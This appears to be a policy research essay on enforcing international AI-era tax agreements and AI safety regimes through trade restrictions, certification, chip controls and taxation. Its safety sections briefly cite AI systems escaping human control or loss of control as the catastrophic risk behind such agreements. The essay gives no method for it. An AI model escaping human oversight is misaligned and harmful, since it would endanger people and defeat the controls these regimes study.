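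A digital services tax is close to a destination-based tax. Companies cannot avoid it by moving their servers, but their home government can still threaten the country that collects it. New taxes on the use of AI would face the same risk as long as most large AI companies are American.

### From profits on paper to machines

Deposits and reported profits can shift from one country to another without anything physical moving. The minimum tax is aimed mainly at this kind of shifting, which the OECD (2026) estimates it will reduce by 23 to 45 percent. The estimated reduction in differences between countries' effective tax rates is 19 to 25 percent, so companies will still find lower taxes in some places than in others.

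The rules leave governments some room to compete for investment in equipment. Under the January 2026 package, certain tax credits for spending or production count as tax that the company has paid. Countries can grant these credits without triggering a top-up tax, up to a cap that can be 5.5 percent of the yearly depreciation of physical equipment. Suppose a data centre has $10 billion of equipment, writes it off evenly over five years and earns a profit of $1 billion a year. The minimum tax on that profit is $150 million. With $2 billion of yearly depreciation, the host country can return up to $110 million through qualifying credits, which lowers the company's effective rate to 4 percent. The cap is unusually high for compute capital because chips wear out or go out of date quickly and are therefore written off over fewer years.

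The first evidence on investment is reassuring but has limited relevance to data centres. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, an OECD working paper from July 2026, compares companies with revenue just above €750 million, which the rules cover, with companies just below. In 2024 the covered companies' effective tax rates rose by one to two percentage points, and they did not reduce investment or employment by a statistically significant amount. But the paper measures each company's investment worldwide, so it would not show a company moving a project from one country to another. The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute are also hundreds of times larger than the ones it compares.

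No defector in these disputes became powerful by defecting. Switzerland and Guernsey grew rich from foreign money, but neither came close to outgrowing the countries that lost it. The United States was already the world's largest economy when it refused the common reporting standard, and its refusal added little to its size. The record supports Trammell and Patel's claim that countries can punish a small haven with little harm to themselves. It also fits their claim that a large state can deter punishment, although most of the threats concerned tariffs and financial access rather than military force. It does not test their central claim, that a low tax could turn a small haven into a state large enough to deter punishment.

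The American exemption might produce a weak version of that test. A company whose parent is in the United States now escapes two taxes that a competitor with a parent in Germany or Japan still faces, so some companies may move their headquarters there. The United States, which won the exemption because it was strong, would then gain tax revenue and legal authority over more of the world's companies, which could make the exemption harder to reverse. Odintz and colleagues report that such moves are among the concerns for the 2029 review. By then governments will have only three years of company returns, and the exemption will cover only one of them.

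## AI safety agreements enforced by trade restrictions

Unlike undercutting a common tax, which only takes revenue from a state's partners, undercutting common safety rules can put people in danger. If a developer attracted by the looser rules builds an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone make a dangerous virus, the damage may reach the state that relaxed them as well as everyone else. Fear of an accident might then hold a regime together where sanctions could not.

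### The payoff table with a shared harm

We can use the earlier payoff table to work out how large that fear has to be. Let *t* be 5 again, so that if there were no harm, a state would gain by undercutting whatever its partner does. Let *h* be the expected harm to each state when one state loosens its rules, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage. If both states loosen their rules, the expected harm doubles.

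| | B keeps the rules | B loosens them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rules** | 3, 3 | −*h*, 5 − *h* |
| **A loosens them** | 5 − *h*, −*h* | 1 − 2*h*, 1 − 2*h* |

A gains 2 by loosening its rules if B keeps its own, and 1 if B loosens them too, but either way A suffers an extra *h*. So when *h* is below 1, both states loosen their rules, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. When *h* is above 2, both keep their rules without any threat of punishment. When *h* is between 1 and 2, each state wants to loosen its rules only if the other keeps them, so the stable outcome is that one state loosens its rules and the other doesn't. At an *h* of 1.5, the state that loosens its rules gets 3.5 and the other gets −1.5.

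In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses a similar game about whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Conitzer also considers the possibility that risks don't add up. If such systems are either always disastrous or never disastrous, and nobody knows which, then one reckless project is as dangerous as two. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, where if one is lighting candles anyway, the other may as well light some too.

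In the table, this would make the harm *h* whether one state loosens its rules or both do. If B loosens its rules, A then does better by loosening its own, however large *h* is. If *h* is above 2, this is an assurance game, and A keeps its rules if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above 1/(*h* − 1). This threshold is one half when *h* is 3 and one tenth when *h* is 11. A large shared harm therefore makes cooperation easier, but each state still needs reassurance that the other will keep its rules.

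*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic about a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In its model, the size of the catastrophic risk does not affect whether a player waits, and players may race even when they expect to end up worse off. Its remedy is for the winner to share the prize, which would mean lowering the 5 in the table. Whether a model produces this result or a more hopeful one depends largely on whether a state thinks its own restraint makes a disaster less likely.

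In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms over time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and once the leading firm gets ahead of it, a disaster can end both firms' profits. The only equilibrium is for both firms to race when the risk is low and for both to show restraint when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

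The simplest case has a constant yearly risk for as long as a firm is ahead of safety research. Two equal firms then do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if that risk is above

(1 − *g*)*m*

where *m* is the growth rate of their profits when both race and *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If *m* is 4 percent and *g* is one half, a risk of 2 percent a year is enough. Either firm might still gain by pulling ahead alone, so this is a condition for wanting an agreement rather than for keeping one. Patience favours restraint here because a disaster destroys future profits. In the earlier example of a growing tax haven, patience made defection more likely.

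### Why disagreement about the harm matters

States act on their own estimates of *h*. Suppose A thinks it is 3 and B thinks it is 0.5, with risks that add up. A expects enough shared harm to keep the rules whatever B does, so it doesn't need to be threatened with a penalty. B expects 4.5 from loosening its rules and 3 from keeping them, so only a penalty above 1.5 will stop it. In a regime of many states, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to leave.

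Such disagreement is realistic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control, so around half or more put the chance lower.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough, and both race if they don't and are nearly level. In a third outcome, similar to the middle range of the payoff table, the leader pauses because it would probably win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and polls to argue that governments are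 likely to take the risk more seriously over time, but they accept that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited.

Small defectors can also do more damage to a safety regime than to a tax regime. A haven with 2 percent of the world's AI compute costs the other states about 2 percent of their tax base. But if that is enough compute to build a dangerous system, the same haven makes a safety agreement fail. The states restricting trade must then keep the defector's compute below an absolute limit, and being larger than the defector is not enough to do that.

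### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a regime that would work as follows.

1. An International AI Organization sets minimum standards. These could require licences for large models, for the firms that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. The organization audits states rather than companies. It certifies those whose regulators apply the standards, and it can monitor companies directly for small states that ask for help.
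3. Certified states ban imports of goods if an uncertified state supplied any of the AI involved in making them.
4. Certified states also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified ones.
5. In the strongest version, a state has to write both bans into its own law to earn a certificate.

Civil aviation is the model for these agreements. A United Nations agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but it has no power to punish countries that fall short. The United States can ban those countries' airlines, and few countries want to lose access to American airports.

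The last step is meant to solve the prisoner's dilemma among the states doing the excluding. In the earlier example of ten states, each could gain $3 billion a year by trading with a defector that the others excluded. Under certification, a state that did so would lose its certificate and its access to the other nine states' markets. If that access were worth $20 billion a year, the state would do better to enforce the ban. The American law on foreign bank accounts similarly required compliant banks to withhold money from noncompliant ones.

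Drezner's doubt that members would punish one another for breaking ranks still applies. Trager and colleagues reply that exclusion would happen by default under domestic law, so governments would need to act together to avoid it. They also cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those with trade or financial provisions were the most likely to succeed.

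In this design, certified states can exclude uncertified ones from their markets and from AI inputs. The main danger is that a large market defects. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, others could follow, which would weaken or end the regime. They also accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified AI system designed its brakes.

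### A coalition of middle powers

Certification works best if the largest economies join. Another proposal starts without the United States or China. Middle powers, which are too weak to win a race to superintelligence, would form a coalition that could press both superpowers to stop.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world output and world population. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have enough output, but less than a tenth of the world's people. They would need to add India, or about four countries the size of Indonesia.

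Members of the agreement would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed an agreed line in its AI research, every member would respond at once. They would first tighten export controls, then escalate to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to take preventive action in self-defence, of the kind Fearon and Powell analyse.

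Acting together spreads the losses from retaliation across the members, and publishing the steps in advance lets outsiders know what to expect. But a coalition at the minimum size would be weaker than the United States. Suppose the coalition has 20 percent of world output, the United States has 25 percent, and they stop trading with each other but still trade with everyone else. In the earlier trade model, the coalition loses about 9 percent of its income and the United States about 7 percent, though trade costs would shrink both losses.

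The coalition's main strength would be in inputs, if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea joined, but the United States has ways to resist even that. Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. In June 2026, the American government also ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Washington could also pressure members one at a time, as it did with Canada, which gave up its digital services tax.

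Supporters of the coalition accept that timing is critical. A superpower that believes it is close to lasting dominance might tolerate years of isolation to achieve it. Forethought recommends nearly the opposite strategy, that middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China and use American need for their help as leverage. That may be easier to carry out, but it gives up on restraining the United States by excluding it.

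### Access to chips as a reward

A coalition can also offer outsiders something they want. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a research institute that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. Taiwan, the Netherlands and other states that control parts of the chip supply would also join.

Members would move their advanced chips into registered clusters and let inspectors check how operators use them. A country that joined could use the coalition's clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would pay part of its costs. Unlike the trade gains in Nordhaus's climate club, these benefits would not shrink as more countries joined. Countries that stayed out could not buy the chips or the machines that make them, and members would ban their AI services. A member that wanted to leave would first have 12 months to help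 disable its clusters. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft agreement also allows sanctions and, if other methods fail, narrow military strikes on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

A narrower version would be a coalition of democracies that reserves chips for its members, which is close to the case Davidson thinks most likely. Trager and colleagues see advantages in such clubs, because countries that trust one another share information more readily and a small group can agree sooner. But outsiders are less likely to regard the club's standards as legitimate, and China would be the main country outside. The other members would depend on the United States for most of their chips and models, so if it left, they would lose most of the benefit of membership.

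### When a superpower stays outside

The members' leverage depends greatly on which superpower stays out. If the United States joins and China does not, the members have about 90 percent of the world's AI compute and most of the inputs for new chips. They could deny China far more than China could deny them, although China could still cut off their supply of rare earths.

That might not be enough to make the world safe. A tenth of the world's AI compute is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, and China makes some of its new chips in its own factories. The United States has also been inconsistent in denying chips to China. In 2025, Brookings reports, it began to require licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips there and later reversed the decision.

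If the United States stayed outside the regime, the excluders would be much weaker. They would have a little over a quarter of the world's AI compute but three-quarters of its economic output, so they would have about one-eighth as much compute per dollar of output as the United States. A ban on American AI services would hurt their own companies badly. They could use their chokepoints to slow the supply of new chips, but the United States would keep the chips it already had, and those might be enough to build the systems the regime is meant to prevent.

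Supporters of these agreements commonly answer that countries should begin early, control the chokepoints and keep membership open. The MIRI team argues that delay makes enforcement harder because better algorithms and chips reduce the size of the cluster a dangerous project needs. If the necessary computing halved every year, a country with a tenth of what it needed would have enough in a little over three years without adding chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that coordination becomes harder as AI development spreads to more countries.

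These are good reasons to act soon against countries that have few chips. They apply much less to the United States, which already has most of them. The MIRI team assumes that both superpowers will join. It would also be difficult to hold the chokepoints for long enough. MIRI's full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would delay superintelligence, possibly for decades, which would give an excluded country a long time to learn to make its own chips.

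Acting early also requires governments to make large sacrifices before they are sure of the danger. *The Closing Window* argues, however, that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules abroad. This makes enforcement more likely, though each government may still prefer to leave it to others.

### Penalties and the decision to join

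A regime has to persuade countries to join and then to comply. Heavy penalties encourage compliance but can deter countries from joining, because inspectors sometimes accuse countries that have complied.

Suppose membership is worth $10 billion to a country and the rules cost it $4 billion. If it joins and secretly breaks the rules, it saves the $4 billion and gains another $2 billion. Inspectors penalise a cheat 30 percent of the time and an honest member 10 percent of the time. If the penalty is *F* billion dollars, an honest member's expected gain is 6 − 0.1*F* billion dollars and a cheat's is 12 − 0.3*F* billion. Honesty is more profitable than cheating once the penalty is above $30 billion, but above $60 billion an honest country does better to stay out.

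The table shows how the limits change with the quality of the inspections.

| Chance of penalising a cheat | Chance of penalising an honest member | Penalty needed to deter cheating | Highest penalty an honest member accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| 30% | 10% | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| 60% | 10% | $12 billion | $60 billion |
| 30% | 5% | $24 billion | $120 billion |

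Better detection lowers the penalty the regime needs without making membership less attractive. Fewer false accusations also lower that penalty, and they make membership more attractive. Excluding outsiders helps too by making it more costly to stay out, but only for countries that exclusion can hurt. If exclusion costs an outsider $3 billion, an honest country in the second row will accept penalties of up to $90 billion.

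*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that companies that rent out computing could do much of the detection. The billing records and technical data they already have can probably show whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing it uses. They can't yet confirm what data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many states adopt the scheme.

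Closer inspection can also deter countries from joining if they fear it will expose their companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave oversight of the most advanced firms to their own national regulators. That protects the secrets, but other states then have to trust those regulators. Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that can hide its progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

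### Current diplomacy

Governments are discussing much milder agreements than these. In September 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that the British prime minister was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. On 30 November, the British Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that it would seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact has four aims:

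- People can control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement mentions no sanctions, import bans, limits on chip exports or other penalties for countries that refuse to sign or break their commitments. Incident reports and independent checks could help detect violations, but no government has yet agreed to act on the findings.

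The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact would try to bring them in rather than exclude them. There is some basis for this, as NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* observes that the two countries appear to be exploring guardrails, especially to keep the most powerful models away from malicious users. Both would suffer if terrorists got hold of such a model, so their estimates of *h* may be closer on this point than on most others.

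Governments may find it hard to agree on how to make AI systems safe. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Without such proof, it is difficult to certify that a system meets a safety standard.

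Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law. Trager and colleagues' design instead starts with national regulators in the leading AI states and relies on each country's own laws to keep uncertified AI out.

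## Ways to enforce a regime without excluding the defector

A government that cannot punish a defector can still tax its own customers and residents, pay the defector to stay, or make promises that it cannot later break. *Policy Responses to Tax Competition* (Agrawal, Poterba and Zidar, 2024) lists sixteen ways to limit tax competition, some of which need a higher authority, such as a federal government. National governments have no such authority above them, so an international regime has to rely on what its members can do alone or by agreement.

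### Taxing AI where people use it

Suppose a regime's members host $2 trillion of machines and tax them at 2.5 percent, which raises $50 billion a year. If 80 percent of the machines leave for a defector, the tax raises only $10 billion. The members could instead charge 5 percent on the $1 trillion a year that their residents spend on AI services. This destination-based tax would also raise $50 billion, and would still do so after the machines had left. If it replaced the tax on machines, owners would have no tax reason to move their machines.

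The defector's size hardly affects collection. A government may have to block a foreign company's sales or payments to make it pay, but blocking one company costs much less than cutting off a whole country.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests such a tax on a model of Britain. The model follows 2,000 simulated people, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world while robots and AI take over most tasks. A foreign company owns the AI, which works alongside office workers, and charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value that the AI and those workers add. In the automated economy the fee comes to about 13 percent of British output. British corporate tax doesn't capture the fee because businesses deduct it as a cost.

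| Tax | Revenue as a share of output | Foreign share of British capital |
|---|---|---|
| None on AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% of robots' income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% of AI value used in Britain | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% of licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The last column falls because the foreign owner spends its untaxed fees on British companies, and a tax leaves it less to spend.

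Wossnig then varied the share of AI computing that took place in Britain. The levy on AI value raised about 3.7 percent of output whether that share was 100 percent or 20 percent. As Wossnig points out, this follows from how the model defines the tax, which applies to value recognised in Britain regardless of where the servers are. The simulation therefore shows what such a levy would raise, but not whether a tax office could measure that value.

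Revenue erodes in two ways in the model. If the owner supplies less AI when it keeps less of the fee, output falls to about 78 percent of its untaxed level, and the levy raises 5 to 25 percent less than it would otherwise. Revenue still grows as the tax rate rises to 40 percent, though Wossnig limits how much damage the tax can do in each period, which may hide a point where revenue would start to fall. The owner can also record its British income in a low-tax country. With higher taxes on the fee, this reduces revenue from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. So the law has to base the tax on what British customers buy, whatever the company's accounts show.

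A destination-based tax needs customers in the states that charge it. A regime without the United States would lack most of the world's AI compute, but it would have about three-quarters of world output and probably a similar share of the spending. If a defector later produced and spent 90 percent of world output, the members could tax only the remaining tenth. That tenth might still be a lot of money, especially if the members' residents owned machines in the defecting state and spent the profits at home.

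The tax also misses profits that owners reinvest, so it does little to limit the concentration of wealth that worries Trammell and Patel. Similarly, a government can require safety tests for every model sold to its residents, but not for a model that a foreign developer keeps to itself.

### Token taxes and retaliation

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a destination-based tax on tokens. If the rate is 10 percent and a customer's tokens cost $1, the AI company owes 10 cents to the country where it bills the customer. The tax exempts business customers and smaller AI companies. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens in up to three steps:

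1. It compares the AI company's figures with its own records.
2. If that fails, it charges for the average number of tokens that such a model uses.
3. If that fails too, auditors inspect how the model produced its answers.

Irwin and colleagues say only the third step would work today, because nobody has solved the technical problems in the other two. For example, a company can split the same text into fewer tokens or hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning. But their proposed tax is a percentage of the bill, so a government that can see what customers pay has less need to count tokens.

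A fixed charge per token would be much worse. Wossnig cites an estimate by the writer Dave Friedman that the price of a token has fallen about 200-fold a year. A charge of 1 cent on tokens that cost $1 is a 1 percent tax. At that rate, the same tokens would cost half a cent a year later, and the charge would be 200 percent of their price.

If the cloud company operates in the defecting country, the government there could forbid it to share the records. People who run an open model on their own chips receive no bill. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find these users, but a defector could refuse to join that too. The gap matters less for businesses, because the tax exempts their use and an ordinary sales tax can cover what they sell.

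Irwin and colleagues accept that the United States or China might use their power to block a token tax, but argue that a "coalition of the willing" with a large market would be harder to stop than one country. As evidence, they cite the European Union's adoption of its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition.

Both of those laws regulate companies, and Washington has fought harder against taxes. Wossnig reports that India, like Canada, dropped its tax on digital companies under American pressure. A coalition would make retaliation more expensive for the United States, but each member could still be offered a separate deal. A general sales tax that happens to cover AI gives Washington less to object to. Nearly every country except the United States already has such a tax, the value-added tax, as Zucman (2023) notes in *Globalisation, taxation and inequality*. It would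 not single out AI companies' profits, but its revenue would grow as people spent more on AI.

A country can also reduce the licence fee instead of taxing it. In Wossnig's model, competition from open models shrinks the fee, and the foreign share of British capital falls from 69 percent towards zero. This would give Washington no tax to retaliate against, but it would also raise no revenue from the fee for the British government.

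### Taxing owners where they live

A defector may host machines owned by residents of member countries, who can be taxed at home. If those residents own $1 trillion of machines in the defector's territory, a 2 percent annual tax on that wealth raises $20 billion a year for their home countries. The defector's army and trade policy do not prevent this, because the taxpayers and much of their other property are outside its territory.

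Owners can move, but perhaps less readily than machines. Wossnig uses research by Jakobsen and colleagues, who found that each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of very rich residents by about 2 percent. A 2 percent tax would then drive out about 4 percent of them. This evidence comes from slow-growing economies, and an owner whose fortune doubles every year would gain much more by leaving.

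An exit tax makes moving expensive. Agrawal and colleagues report that the American exit tax, which applies to people who give up their citizenship, is 23.8 percent above an exemption of $767,000. Zucman proposes that a country keep taxing rich people for 10 or 15 years after they leave, with a credit for taxes paid in their new country. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a 15-year rule removes about half the benefit of escaping a constant annual tax.

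Fast growth weakens Zucman's rule. If a fortune doubles every year, a 2 percent tax raises more in the eleventh year than in the first ten combined, so an owner who waits out a ten-year rule escapes most of the tax. An exit tax works better if investors foresee the growth, because the share price on the day the owner leaves already reflects it.

Neither measure applies to people who have always lived in the defecting state. In Wossnig's model, a wealth tax works well for the United States, where the AI's owners live, but Britain cannot tax those owners. If the United States is the defector, the other states can tax only their own residents' shares in American companies.

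### When the host refuses information

A tax on owners also requires the tax office to know what they own. Zucman points out that a government can audit its own banks but has no way to check what foreign banks report about its residents. The exchange of bank data also leaves out property. Zucman and three colleagues matched Norwegian tax returns to records of property in Dubai. Of 227 owners who were tax residents of Norway, only 66 had declared their Dubai property.

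Shell companies can conceal who owns a data centre, even though the building itself is harder to hide than a flat. The World Inequality Report's *Global vs Unilateral Perspectives on Tax Justice* (2021) proposes a global register of assets, which would make governments less dependent on what tax havens choose to reveal. Much of the information would come from central securities depositories, the institutions that record who holds shares and bonds. Those in Norway, China and South Africa can identify the final owner. The main American depository records only brokers and other intermediaries, so the register's largest gap would be in the country where most owners of AI compute have their shares.

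### Stopping capital from leaving

Capital controls apply before the machines move abroad. A government might forbid its residents to build data centres abroad, or require a licence to do so. In the earlier example, a regime that loses 60 percent of new investment ends up with 40 percent of world capital. If controls halved the loss to 30 percent, it would end up with 70 percent.

thezvi thinks major powers that wanted a planetary wealth tax could enforce it with such controls and pressure on weaker states, but that offers little help when the defector is itself a major power. Controls also cannot stop machines that are already abroad from building more machines. Once a haven has self-replicating factories, its capital can grow without any new investment from the regime.

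Even effective controls have economic costs, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that limits on mobility may do more economic harm than the tax competition they prevent. But when capital is free to leave, Bennett (2021) observes in *The capital flight quadrilemma*, governments that design policies to attract investors give up many other policies, while those that accept capital flight lose part of their capital stock and tax base.

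### Collecting the tax that another state leaves unpaid

The World Inequality Report describes a way for one state to act alone against low taxes elsewhere. The state picks a reference rate, such as 25 percent, and calculates how much less tax each multinational pays than it would at that rate. It collects the whole shortfall from its own companies and part of the shortfall from foreign companies, in proportion to the share of their sales made in that state.

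Suppose an AI company based in a defector earns $100 billion and pays 5 percent tax there. If the regime's minimum rate is 25 percent, the shortfall is $20 billion. If 60 percent of the company's sales are to customers in the regime, the members collect $12 billion of that, and the company pays $17 billion in all. The global minimum tax has a similar backstop, but it divides the money according to where a company has workers and equipment. Dividing it by sales suits compute capital better, because a company can move its chips much more easily than its customers.

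According to the World Inequality Report, if the European Union had applied the 25 percent rate in 2021, it would have collected about €170 billion more from its own multinationals and €30 billion from foreign ones. A single member that acted first would have raised its corporate tax revenue by close to 70 percent. These estimates do not account for retaliation.

A company can reduce the tax it owes by changing its nationality. Suppose a German company has a tax shortfall of €1 billion and makes 20 percent of its sales in Germany. Germany collects the full €1 billion while the company is German, but only €200 million after it moves. The World Inequality Report therefore recommends stricter rules on changing nationality. The move would save the company nothing if every country where it had customers collected its share of the shortfall.

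The World Inequality Report predicted that other countries would follow a first mover rather than let it collect the revenue, setting off a race to the top. Tax havens followed this logic when they adopted top-up taxes, but the American exemption stopped the race where other countries feared retaliation more than they wanted the revenue.

### What it costs to pay a state to stay

A regime can also offer a possible defector enough to make staying worthwhile. In the earlier example, two large states have $140 billion of machines each, a small one has $20 billion, and each point of difference in tax between any two of them moves $5 billion of machines from one to the other.

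If all three states charge 15 percent, the small state collects $3 billion a year and each large state collects $21 billion. If the small state leaves and the others keep their rate, it collects the most by charging 8.5 percent. That rate attracts $65 billion of machines from the large states and raises the small state's revenue to $7.2 billion, while each large state loses $4.9 billion. The large states would therefore have to pay the small state $4.2 billion a year to stay, which would save them a combined $9.75 billion.

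The small state demands more money to stay when leaving becomes more attractive, but the effect on the bargain depends on why leaving has become more attractive. Suppose automation makes machines twice as mobile. The small state could then collect $12.8 billion outside the regime, so it would demand $9.8 billion to stay. But its departure would now cost the large states $21 billion, so they would have even more reason to pay.

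The bargain fails if the small state wants something from defecting that the others do not lose. It might value the military strength or political influence that comes with hosting so many machines. The table includes the yearly value of such benefits in the small state's price.

| Value of other benefits | Payment the small state needs | What the large states have left |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4.2 billion | $5.5 billion |
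| $3 billion | $7.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $5.5 billion | $9.7 billion | about $0 |
| $8 billion | $12.2 billion | −$2.5 billion |

Threatening to exclude a state lowers the payment needed to keep it in the regime. If exclusion would cost the small state $3 billion a year, it would settle for $1.2 billion instead of the $4.2 billion in the first row. The threat reduces the payment less as exclusion becomes less harmful. Paying a small state to stay can prevent this, because a state that stays never attracts the capital that would have made it strong. But a country as large as the United States can keep growing inside the regime and demand more each year.

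States also have to agree on who pays. In the first row, either large state would gain by paying the whole $4.2 billion, but each would rather the other paid. Payments could also tempt other states to threaten to leave. And if a regime pays off havens one at a time, the last one may cost the most, as Elsayyad and Konrad showed.

Within a federation, the central government can make such payments. Agrawal and colleagues describe a grant to each state equal to the revenue its tax increase sends to other states. In the earlier example, where two states both charge 10 percent, a state that raises its rate by a point sends $1 billion of revenue to its neighbour, so its grant would be $1 billion. They consider such grants almost impossible to arrange between countries.

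### Revenue shares, access and equity

Instead of cash, a regime could offer a share of tax revenue. Under Pillar One, an OECD plan for very large multinationals, the countries where a company has customers could tax a quarter of its profits above a 10 percent margin. If a company earns $60 billion on sales of $200 billion, $40 billion of the profit is above the margin, and those countries could tax $10 billion of it. If a tenth of the sales were in France, France could tax $1 billion. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests raising the share from a quarter to as much as half, which would let France tax $2 billion.

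This would reward the many countries that use AI without owning much of it. But the money would come from countries that now tax the profits, above all the United States, whose objections are the main reason Pillar One has stalled. A revenue share meant to keep the United States in a regime would have to send money the other way, from poorer countries to a richer one.

Guaranteed access to AI services would appeal most to countries with few machines. Its value depends on who keeps the gains from AI. In the conversation with Patel and Trammell, Alex Imas contrasted electricity, which mostly benefited the people who used it, with social media, where the platforms kept much of the profit. If AI resembles electricity, a country can buy what it needs from several suppliers and has little use for a guarantee. If a few companies can charge what they like, a promised price is worth much more. Either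 way, the promise does not attract a state that already hosts most of the machines.

A government that owns shares in AI companies has the same claim on their profits whether their data centres are at home or in a defecting country. If it owns 5 percent of companies that earn $400 billion in profit, its share is $20 billion. Trammell suggested that poorer countries could buy shares through a state fund or subsidise their citizens to do so. He did not think companies staying private made this very difficult yet, since private companies account for well under 20 percent of the total value of American companies above a small size.

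A government can also take shares as a tax. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by US Senator Bernie Sanders that would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of stock to start a public fund. After the transfer, the companies could not avoid the tax by moving their machines, although they might leave before the law took effect.

Using equity to hold a tax regime together can give a government a new reason to oppose the tax. A tax that takes $40 billion from the companies' profits costs a government with a 5 percent stake $2 billion, which may be more than it collects from the tax. The defector's government could also seize the shares, unless they are in companies based elsewhere.

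### Treaties that start only when enough states join

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until a set number of states have ratified it. Suppose there are ten equal states, and keeping a common tax costs a state $4 billion a year but brings every state, including that one, $1 billion. A state that keeps the tax alone has a net loss of $3 billion a year, while all ten keeping it gives each a net gain of $6 billion.

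If the treaty takes effect only when all ten states join, a state that refuses gets nothing, so joining is its best choice. But every state then has a veto. The other nine stand to gain $54 billion together, and a state could demand much of that in return for joining.

A lower threshold removes the veto but lets some states benefit without paying. If the treaty needs only eight of the ten states and exactly eight join, each member gains $4 billion and each outsider gains $8 billion. No member wants to leave, because that would end the treaty, but every state would rather be one of the two outsiders.

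The threshold determines how much power the United States has over an AI regime. The Roosevelt Institute's *America Is Becoming the World's Largest Tax Haven* criticizes the United States for having demanded weaker agreements and then refused to sign them, as in the OECD's negotiations on multinationals. It recommends that the rest of the world go ahead without it, as a "G-minus-one". This is more practical for a tax on customers than for a tax on machines, because the United States has most of the machines.

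These clauses are better at starting a treaty than at keeping it going. Suppose one of the eight members leaves, and the treaty says it must end if that happens. The other seven would gain $3 billion each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would probably agree to continue. The state that left would then gain $7 billion instead of $4 billion. The clause deters a state from leaving only if the remaining members cannot reverse their commitment to end the treaty.

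### Pledges to match a tax cut

States could also promise to match any tax cut by another member. In the earlier case, ten states compete and a slight tax cut attracts all the capital. A government in that case with a yearly discount factor of 0.96 keeps the common tax only if the others respond to a cut within about two and a half years. If the other members' rates fell automatically on the same day, a cut would attract no capital from them.

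Under a matching pledge, if one member drops its rate to zero, every other member must do the same. This deters a government that wants revenue, but it gives a government that joined to destroy the tax what it wants. A minimum rate for the other members would limit the damage, but the defector could then undercut it.

### Detecting a breach and affording the response

Trammell and Patel hope that AI could monitor such agreements and make punishment certain. Better monitoring would help most against secret breaches. Zucman suspects that many tax offices make little systematic use of the bank data they already receive, and AI could match those records to tax returns at low cost. Irwin and colleagues also suggest research into chips that can certify what they have run. But havens advertise their low rates, so the countries excluding them would learn little from better monitoring.

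Even perfect detection won't deter a state from breaking the rules if the penalty costs it less than it gains. Suppose a state gains $5 billion by cheating and the penalty would cost it $8 billion. If other states have a 50 percent chance of catching it, the expected penalty is only $4 billion, so it cheats. If AI makes detection certain, it complies. But if the state grows until the same penalty costs it only $3 billion, it cheats even though detection is certain.

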